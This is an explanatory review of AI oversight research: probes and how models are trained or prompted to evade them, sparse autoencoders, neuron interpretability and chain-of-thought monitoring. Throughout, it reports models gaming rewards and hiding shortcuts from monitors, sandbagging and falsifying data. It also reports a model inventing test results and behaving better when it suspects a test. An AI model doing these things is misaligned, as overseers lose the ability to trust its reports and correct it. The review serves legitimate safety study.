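Evading a probe can also make the model less capable. When the researchers had the model write database queries while evading a probe that detects such code, it still wrote them but made more mistakes. This loss of capability could matter for weapons development or hacking, which are harder than writing the short harmful answers in most tests.

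An attacker can make progress with much less information. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, had language models write conversations to mislead a probe that detects high-stakes situations, such as medical emergencies. After each batch, the attacking model learned which conversations had worked and why. The probe missed 8% of the high-stakes conversations in GPT-5's first batch and 64% in the second half of the run. When GPT-5 tried to cause false alarms, its success rate rose from 20% to 88%. Weaker attackers did far worse, and one open-weight model hardly improved.

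The successful conversations show that the probe had learned to respond to superficial cues in the wording. It missed an urgent problem with hospital drug pumps when the message was in dry, administrative language. It raised an alarm over a $0.99 purchase of digital paintbrushes because the licence mentioned damages and arbitration. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined their own lie detector and found a similar weakness in the one example they analysed. The detector responded mainly to whether a statement was true, but it also relied on superficial cues that a person could write a sentence to exploit.

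Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, found that feedback gave their attacker no advantage over repeating its first attempt. Their attacker had to get past the probe and also obtain a harmful answer, whereas Blandfort and Graham's attackers wrote both sides of the conversation and did not have to make a model do anything. Blandfort and Graham's probe also covered only one subject, and another language model judged which conversations were really high-stakes. Their failure rates show how much a capable attacker can learn from feedback, but for these reasons they are weak evidence of how often a jailbreaker would succeed.

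### Training a model against a probe

Developers might also use a probe in training, for example to reward honesty. But the model could learn to hide dishonesty from the probe instead of becoming honest. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers could lose their means of checking the model.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested how easily a model can learn to evade probes. They used reinforcement learning to reward three open-weight models for giving harmful answers that a probe did not detect. With false positives limited to 1%, a linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 59% to 82% of the answers. Probes that used attention caught at least 98%. A linear probe that took the highest token score caught about 95% on two of the models, and the third model evaded it only by producing useless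 answers. Taking the highest score seems to help against this kind of training as well as against long prompts, probably because a model cannot hide one suspicious token among many harmless ones.

McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results for attention probes in *Neural Chameleons*. They trained models to hide 11 harmless concepts, such as HTML and Finnish, whenever the prompt stated that a probe was looking for that concept. The models could then also hide deception and harmfulness, which they had not been trained to hide, with little loss of general ability. They also evaded new probes trained on the finished models. Combining probes from eight layers, or using attention probes, reduced the evasion but did not eliminate it.

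One likely reason for the difference is the training signal. Gupta and Jenner's models received only a reward, while McGuinness and colleagues used a far more informative signal by calculating how each change to the model would alter the probe's score. The researchers in both studies deliberately rewarded evasion, so neither study shows that models learn to hide on their own. The original models in *Neural Chameleons* did not react to the announcement.

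Developers who train against a probe want better behaviour, not evasion, and here the result depends on whether they keep the probe up to date. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments with open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The training loss for each token was

max(0, 1 + *z*)

where *z* is the probe's score, so the loss disappears once every score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. When the probe stayed fixed, this loss fell to zero, but the models went on giving harmful answers. Their activations had merely moved to the other side of the probe's boundary. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the models became much less harmful. In a separate experiment, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 47% to between 63%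 and 75%, depending on the type of probe.

The researchers then trained new linear probes to see whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. They measured the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. For harmfulness, this chance was 88% to 89% before training and 85% to 90% after. For dishonesty, it stayed at 98% to 99%. In these experiments, training against an updated probe did not noticeably reduce the developers' ability to check the model with a new one.

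The training also made the models harder to tamper with. Removing the internal direction for refusal raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07. The probe-trained models rarely refused outright, so there was little refusal to remove. They often misread the request or produced broken text instead. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. These failures occurred because the probe penalised harmful answers without indicating what a good answer would be. The honesty training did not have this side effect.

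These results are hard to extend to frontier models, which are much larger and go through far more training. The researchers also did not try attacks designed to defeat their method. A new probe can detect only what its examples contain, and *Neural Chameleons* shows how a model could exploit that. Its models behaved normally while the researchers collected activations for the new probes, and hid only when the announcement appeared. A developer who tested such a model without the announcement would find the probe worked well.

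## Interpretability tools that inspect how a model works

A probe can show that a model's activations resemble those behind known dishonest answers, but not how the model arrived at an answer. It can only detect properties that a developer thought to label. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the model computes its answers, partly in the hope of finding problems that nobody knew to look for.

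Interpretability tools have helped auditors find a hidden objective planted in a model, and they can detect signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test. But they leave much of every large model unexplained, so they are better at finding faults than at showing that a model has none.

### Detecting a property and explaining a mechanism

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron does, but not why these operations together produce the behaviour they see. This makes it hard to certify a model as safe. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that understanding the mechanisms inside AI systems will give people more assurance about how those systems behave.

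A probe that picks out dishonest answers may be responding only to superficial cues in the wording. A mechanistic explanation is a stronger claim, for example that a certain part of the model causes the dishonesty. If that is true, switching that part off should make the answers honest and change little else. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that the field's explanations must be causal in this way, and that researchers can assess how faithfully an explanation fits the model.

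Interventions can mislead too. Turning a part up shows that it can produce a behaviour, but the model may not normally use it for that. Turning a part off may have no effect because another part takes over. A large change can also push the activations far outside their usual range, where the model may behave in ways it never would in normal use.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, which researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. The directions can't all be at right angles, but in a large space they can come close. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. If 20 other concepts are active at equal strength,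 their overlaps partly cancel and distort the reading of any one concept by about √20 × 1.6%, or 7%. With 2,000 others active, the distortion would be about 70%. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions, called features. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

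*f* = max(0, *W*_e *x* + *b*_e)

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*_i

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises differences between the rebuilt activation and the real one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each feature's direction in the decoder has length 1, so training can't reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

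For example, an autoencoder could build the activation (2, 1) from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 2 and 1. It could also use a single feature, (0.894, 0.447), with a strength of 2.236. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.30 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The penalty therefore favours giving a frequent combination its own feature. It also favours slightly understating every strength, so some error is built in.

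Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, people or language models read the passages that activate each feature most and write a label for it. The label is a guess based on a sample of inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to the label.

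### Steering

Researchers can test a label by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

*x*_new = *x* + α*v*

Here *v* is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. If the label is right, a positive α should bring the concept into the model's output and a negative one should suppress it. In a public demonstration in 2024, Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level, and the model brought the bridge into conversations on almost any subject. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends the demonstration as an intuitive introduction.

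Developers can also steer a model without an autoencoder, by subtracting the average activation for one set of texts from the average for another to get *v*. In 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues compared the methods in the AxBench benchmark. Asking for the concept in the prompt controlled the models better than any kind of steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive with the best of the trained methods.

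### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, trace how active features affect one another on a single prompt, which a list of those features does not show. The researchers first train transcoders, which are similar to the autoencoder but predict a block of neurons' output from its input. They then build a substitute model in which transcoder features replace the neurons, holding fixed the model's patterns of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

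With attention fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple product:

effect = strength of the earlier feature × overlap between what it writes and what the later feature reads

If a feature for Texas has a strength of 3 and its overlap with a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, the Texas feature contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the "Austin" feature. The software draws these contributions as a graph and removes the minor ones. It also adds nodes for the error, which is the part of the activations that the transcoders did not reproduce.

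The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because the graph predicted the effect of the change before the researchers made it.

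The same method helped explain a jailbreak. The graph indicated that the model detected the danger only after it had begun to answer, and then finished the sentence because features for grammatical consistency outweighed those for refusal. A developer could use such a result to decide what kind of training example to add.

Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves unexplained why the model attended to one token and not another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap in GPT-2 by training more transcoders to reproduce the attention patterns. Typically, 10 to 20 features were active on each token. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that a complete replacement of this kind works for a frontier model.

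### The refusal direction

In the best-known safety finding from steering, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that each model's refusals largely depended on a single direction in its activations. Removing that direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Because these interventions changed the models' behavior, they are stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a probe's accuracy would be. The models' general abilities changed little, so they still had the knowledge to answer requests they had previously refused.

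In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal is controlled by several independent directions, and by whole regions of directions, rather than by a single one. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Strengthening the harmfulness signal made a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal made it refuse without changing its judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left that judgement intact, so a safeguard that reads the judgement might catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

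These results support the view that much safety training is shallow. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour close to the base model's. They made safety more durable by training on examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Training can also spread the behaviour more widely through the model. The probe-trained Llama model, for example, stayed harmless after researchers removed its refusal direction. The weakness can therefore be avoided, although ordinary refusal training tends to leave it in place.

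### Searching for a hidden objective

Steering and graphs work best when researchers already know which behaviour to study, but an auditor looking at a new model does not know this in advance. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover an objective they knew nothing about.

The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these errors and trained it not to reveal its aim. The model also exploited errors it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than separate habits.

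Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The exercise shows that deeper access can help a great deal, but not how much interpretability helps by itself. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the invented documents were in that data. Four teams are a very small sample, and they all knew there was something to find. An auditor of a real model would have to decide when to stop looking, and might find no document that describes the problem.

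### Checks in recent Claude system cards

Interpretability is now part of Anthropic's pre-release assessments of models. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which describes the activation at a given token in ordinary words. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts with this tool and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

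The investigator found ten patterns of behaviour. In some cases, the model seemed to believe it was in a fake environment that tested whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. In others, it reasoned at length about a harmful action it had apparently already decided to take, or acted as if the user had approved something the user had never mentioned. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of serious misalignment and had seen similar ones in earlier models.

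In one example, the model wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a game and reported that the second won decisively in its tests. It had run no tests and had no way to run any in that conversation. The tool described the model's state at that point as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The other example was a simulated conversation, spread over many months, with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well and encouraged the user to see a therapist, but the tool's descriptions presented the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

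The game is the stronger case, because anyone reading the transcript can verify that the model made the result up. The tool adds evidence that the model had the relevant information and was not simply confused. The second reading is harder to check, though much later the model did wonder in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a test. In both cases, the descriptions come from a model that could itself be wrong, and a description alone does not show that the state caused the behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, and the activations all came from an early version of the model. The ten patterns are therefore weak evidence of how often the released model does such things.

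Anthropic reported that on 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for internal awareness of being tested, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the judge linked the awareness to a definite choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, so readers cannot tell how much to discount the test results.

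Outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. In a task that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, chosen because earlier results there had been especially informative, so it does not give a general rate.

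Interpretability can help measure this effect without relying on what the prompt reveals. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reran its tests, and misbehaviour rose somewhat. Researchers cannot be sure that suppressing them removes the awareness and nothing else, but it is a more direct test than counting how often the model mentions being tested.

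### What the tools leave out

An explanation built from features covers only what the autoencoder reproduces. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is roughly the difference between one generation of models and the next, so what the autoencoder fails to reproduce matters, and nobody knows what it contains.

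Attribution graphs have the same problem. Anthropic's best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analyzing even a short prompt took hours of human work.

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler tools. In 2025 Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared them with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including ones with little data or wrong labels, where they expected the autoencoders to help. Adding autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. A team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda found that a linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while classifiers built on a few autoencoder features did worse. The team then reduced its work on autoencoders.

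That comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it detects. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. An auditor who doesn't know what is hidden in a model can't label examples of it, but an autoencoder's list of features may still suggest where to look.

Other results raise doubts about the features themselves. Astral Codex Ten notes that different teams mapping the same model got different features. Claflin adds in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders can rebuild activations accurately and still contain features with mixed meanings. Some common quality scores are nearly as high for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as for those trained on trained networks. A high score therefore does not prove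 that the features reflect anything the model computes.

Small changes to the input can also alter an explanation. In 2025 Aaron Li and colleagues looked for slight edits to a text that would change which autoencoder features were active. They succeeded in most of their scenarios, with little effect on the model's own activations. An observer relying on the features would therefore have drawn a different conclusion, even though the model was processing the text in much the same way. An attacker could use such edits to mislead a monitor based on features, just as attackers have misled probes.

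### The return to single neurons

The main argument for autoencoders was that neurons could not be understood directly. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, raters scored how well they could interpret each unit of a small model, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median autoencoder feature scored 12. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to make the case for autoencoders, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence.

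The most famous polysemantic neuron, in a 2014 image model called InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape, which both contain. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. Other neurons seem to start responding to related things during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the final examples might think the mixture was arbitrary.

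In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In the older GPT-2 XL, about 70% of a sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023.

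A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap, but the definitions can explain some of it. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on what counts as one job rather than two, and on whether weak activations are included. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay defines a single job too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

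*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) provided better evidence by testing descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through intervention and prediction. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations studied to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the effect comes from a small number of strong activations. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

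The 95% is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires, because most of the passages the judge picks out could be false alarms, as with classifiers that screen for rare attacks. A 2.9% average loss could also be consistent with a much larger effect on some rare behaviour. The repair test is the most informative of these results for safety, because it measures how much of the neuron's effect on the model a description captures, and it shows that descriptions miss part of it.

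In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fired for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promoted the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

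These findings considerably weaken the case for autoencoders. Neurons need no extra training, and because they are the model's own parts, a full account of them has no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neuron-based explanations can be as compact as those based on autoencoder features, which removes another supposed advantage of autoencoders. But these findings do not disprove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition, so finding cleaner neurons does not settle how a model stores all its concepts. A direction spread over thousands of neurons could still matter even if each neuron has one main role.

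Neurons have proved useful in practice, though not clearly better than trained tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without any labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find planted behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, which agrees with relearning tests.

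### Can interpretability show that a model is safe?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to a medical scan. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would examine it for tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. If the scan found a problem, the developer would retrain the model and scan it again. Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The argument for a scan is that a deceptive model can behave well when it recognises a behavioural test. A scan would not depend on the model's cooperation, and it would be an independent check as long as the developer did not train the model to pass it.

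Nanda in effect replied a month later, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that a model can fake good behaviour but doubts that interpretability will detect this reliably enough. Current tools leave part of every model unexplained, and deception could be in that part. Deception is also unlikely to be a single, simple feature, since it depends on what the model believes, what it wants someone else to believe, and why. A capable model might also learn to disguise its internal states. Nanda therefore recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, for example to make behavioural tests harder for a model to recognise.

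Amodei responds to doubts about the tools' reliability by proposing to measure it with planted faults, as in the hidden-objective exercise. This is the right kind of test, but it would need many more trials. Even if auditors found all of 20 planted objectives, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. That limit would apply only to objectives like the planted ones. A fault that developed during ordinary training might leave different traces, and a model that had learned to hide its faults would be a different case again.

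The neuron findings gave the optimists a new reply. Cammarata argues that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand, because it narrows down what they can be doing. On this view, it may be easier to map a whole network than to search it for "deception", which probably consists of many smaller parts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how success would let developers turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating and monitor its internal state continuously while people use it.

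Nanda's objection also applies to a map, because knowing the parts does not guarantee knowing what every combination of them does. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects, which looks innocent, could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had defended the field against dismissive critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

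Both sides would take a discovered fault seriously, and a developer can confirm it by intervening on the model and delay the release. They disagree about how much weight to give a scan that finds no fault. At present it should count for little, because the tools miss an unknown share of what a model computes and nobody has measured how often they overlook a real problem. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic combined interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing for Mythos 5.2, and that it acknowledged that the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

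## Monitoring the model's written reasoning

Many frontier models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer or act, which makes it easier to interpret than their activations. A developer can have a second model read this chain of thought and flag signs of deception, cheating or sabotage. Such monitors have caught misbehaviour that is hard to recognise from a model's actions alone. But they depend on the model writing down the relevant reasoning, and OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra does this less than its predecessor.

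### Why written reasoning can reveal intent

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the next token. Reasoning that needs more steps has to build on tokens the model has already written, which a monitor can read.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, measured how well models answer multi-step questions without writing out their reasoning. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step ones.

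A model's written reasoning is most useful when its actions are ambiguous. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers could look the same in both cases, but its reasoning might reveal an intention to underperform.

This kind of monitoring works only if the model must reason in text to do the task and the text reflects what drives its behaviour. Simple cheating may need no written planning, so a monitor may find no sign of it in the text. A model may also decide for one reason and write down another.

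In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations called the method a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

Early evidence on the first condition was encouraging, because models struggled to hide reasoning that a task required. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models had to solve a hard science problem while appearing to reason about a different science. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this undetected.

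### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to work out a fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. Reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. For example, if a model writes that it will fake a test result but gives a false reason, a monitor can still catch the fake. Faithful reasoning may also be too compressed for a monitor to follow.

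*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured one kind of unfaithfulness by asking models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so the argument cannot have determined the answer. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These are old models and had no reason to hide anything, so we can infer little from the low rates about a model that does.

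Monitorability also depends on where in the reasoning the important information has its effect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted hint mainly affected the final answer than when an extra condition shaped the intermediate steps. A model that has been given the answer can write an ordinary-looking solution that leads to it.

To measure monitorability, OpenAI asks a monitor a question about what a model did and compares the monitor's judgement with the truth. The score combines two rates:

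score = share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Reinforcement learning often rewards shortcuts that the developer did not intend. For example, a coding model might make the tests pass without solving the problem. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that monitors caught more of these shortcuts when they could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

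One option is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The run was not part of training Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

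During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. A developer who monitored only the words would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

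A model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals a shortcut can either stop taking shortcuts or stop mentioning them. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, the grader deducts 0.9 if the reasoning reveals a shortcut, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. The model then earns 0.1 points if it takes a shortcut and mentions it, an average of 0.3 if it tries honestly, and 1 if it takes a shortcut without mentioning it. Training therefore favours hiding the shortcut, which only requires different wording, over solving the task honestly, which may require skills the model lacks. Models trained against a fixed probe likewise learned to evade it without becoming less harmful.

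In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although one small run is not enough to tell how large the effect would be in a frontier model. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

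Anthropic has accidentally exposed the reasoning of production models to the reward signal during training. A technical error caused this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had also affected Opus 4.6.

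Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward system received would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of samples. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Developers can also alter only the reasoning in many samples and see whether the reward changes.

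Nobody has shown how much these errors changed the Claude models. Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but does not think the errors are the main cause.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI appears to have largely avoided such accidents, but it reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the two models on four measures.

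| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Did the test tell the model to evade a monitor? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | No |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | No |
| Success at following instructions about how to write its reasoning (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% | No |
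| Share of deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of its reasoning caught | Nearly 100% | Under 11% | Yes |

The decline also appears in ordinary tests, where OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion. Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

In two tests, however, it remained. One added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's written reasoning seemed to justify them independently. More text would not help a monitor much there, because the text leaves out the opinion's influence.

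Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this is a real improvement, since Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Monitors that saw everything, including the written reasoning, generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

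OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. They therefore measure Astra's ability to evade rather than its tendency to. One test gives better evidence of a tendency, because OpenAI didn't ask Astra to hide anything. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor of its reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned to Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer. The same kind of mention made no clear difference in a sandbagging test.

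Letting the monitor also see the model's actions helps it catch some misbehaviour, but not all. A monitor with the full record caught every successful attack on the decoy server. Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost no sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly, which is a serious problem for any release decision that relies on tests of dangerous abilities.

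Astra still could not hide reasoning that it needed for a task. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve maths problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens while doing a programming job. A monitor with the full record detected this every time. A plan that requires long deliberation would therefore probably still be visible, but Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. The 30.9-minute estimate in the table comes from UK AISI, which cautions that it may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

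Astra did better than Sol in alignment tests, with fewer than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks. OpenAI's production monitor reads reasoning as well as actions, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. This is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because many serious violations, such as deleting a user's data without permission, are visible in the actions.

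Awareness of being tested is a bigger complication. In a simulated research task run by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, 41% to 51% of Astra's reasoning samples included the possibility that it might be in a test, depending on its reasoning effort. Apollo therefore does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The testers knew about this only because it appeared in Astra's written reasoning. A model that wrote less could look better aligned and give testers less reason to doubt the result.

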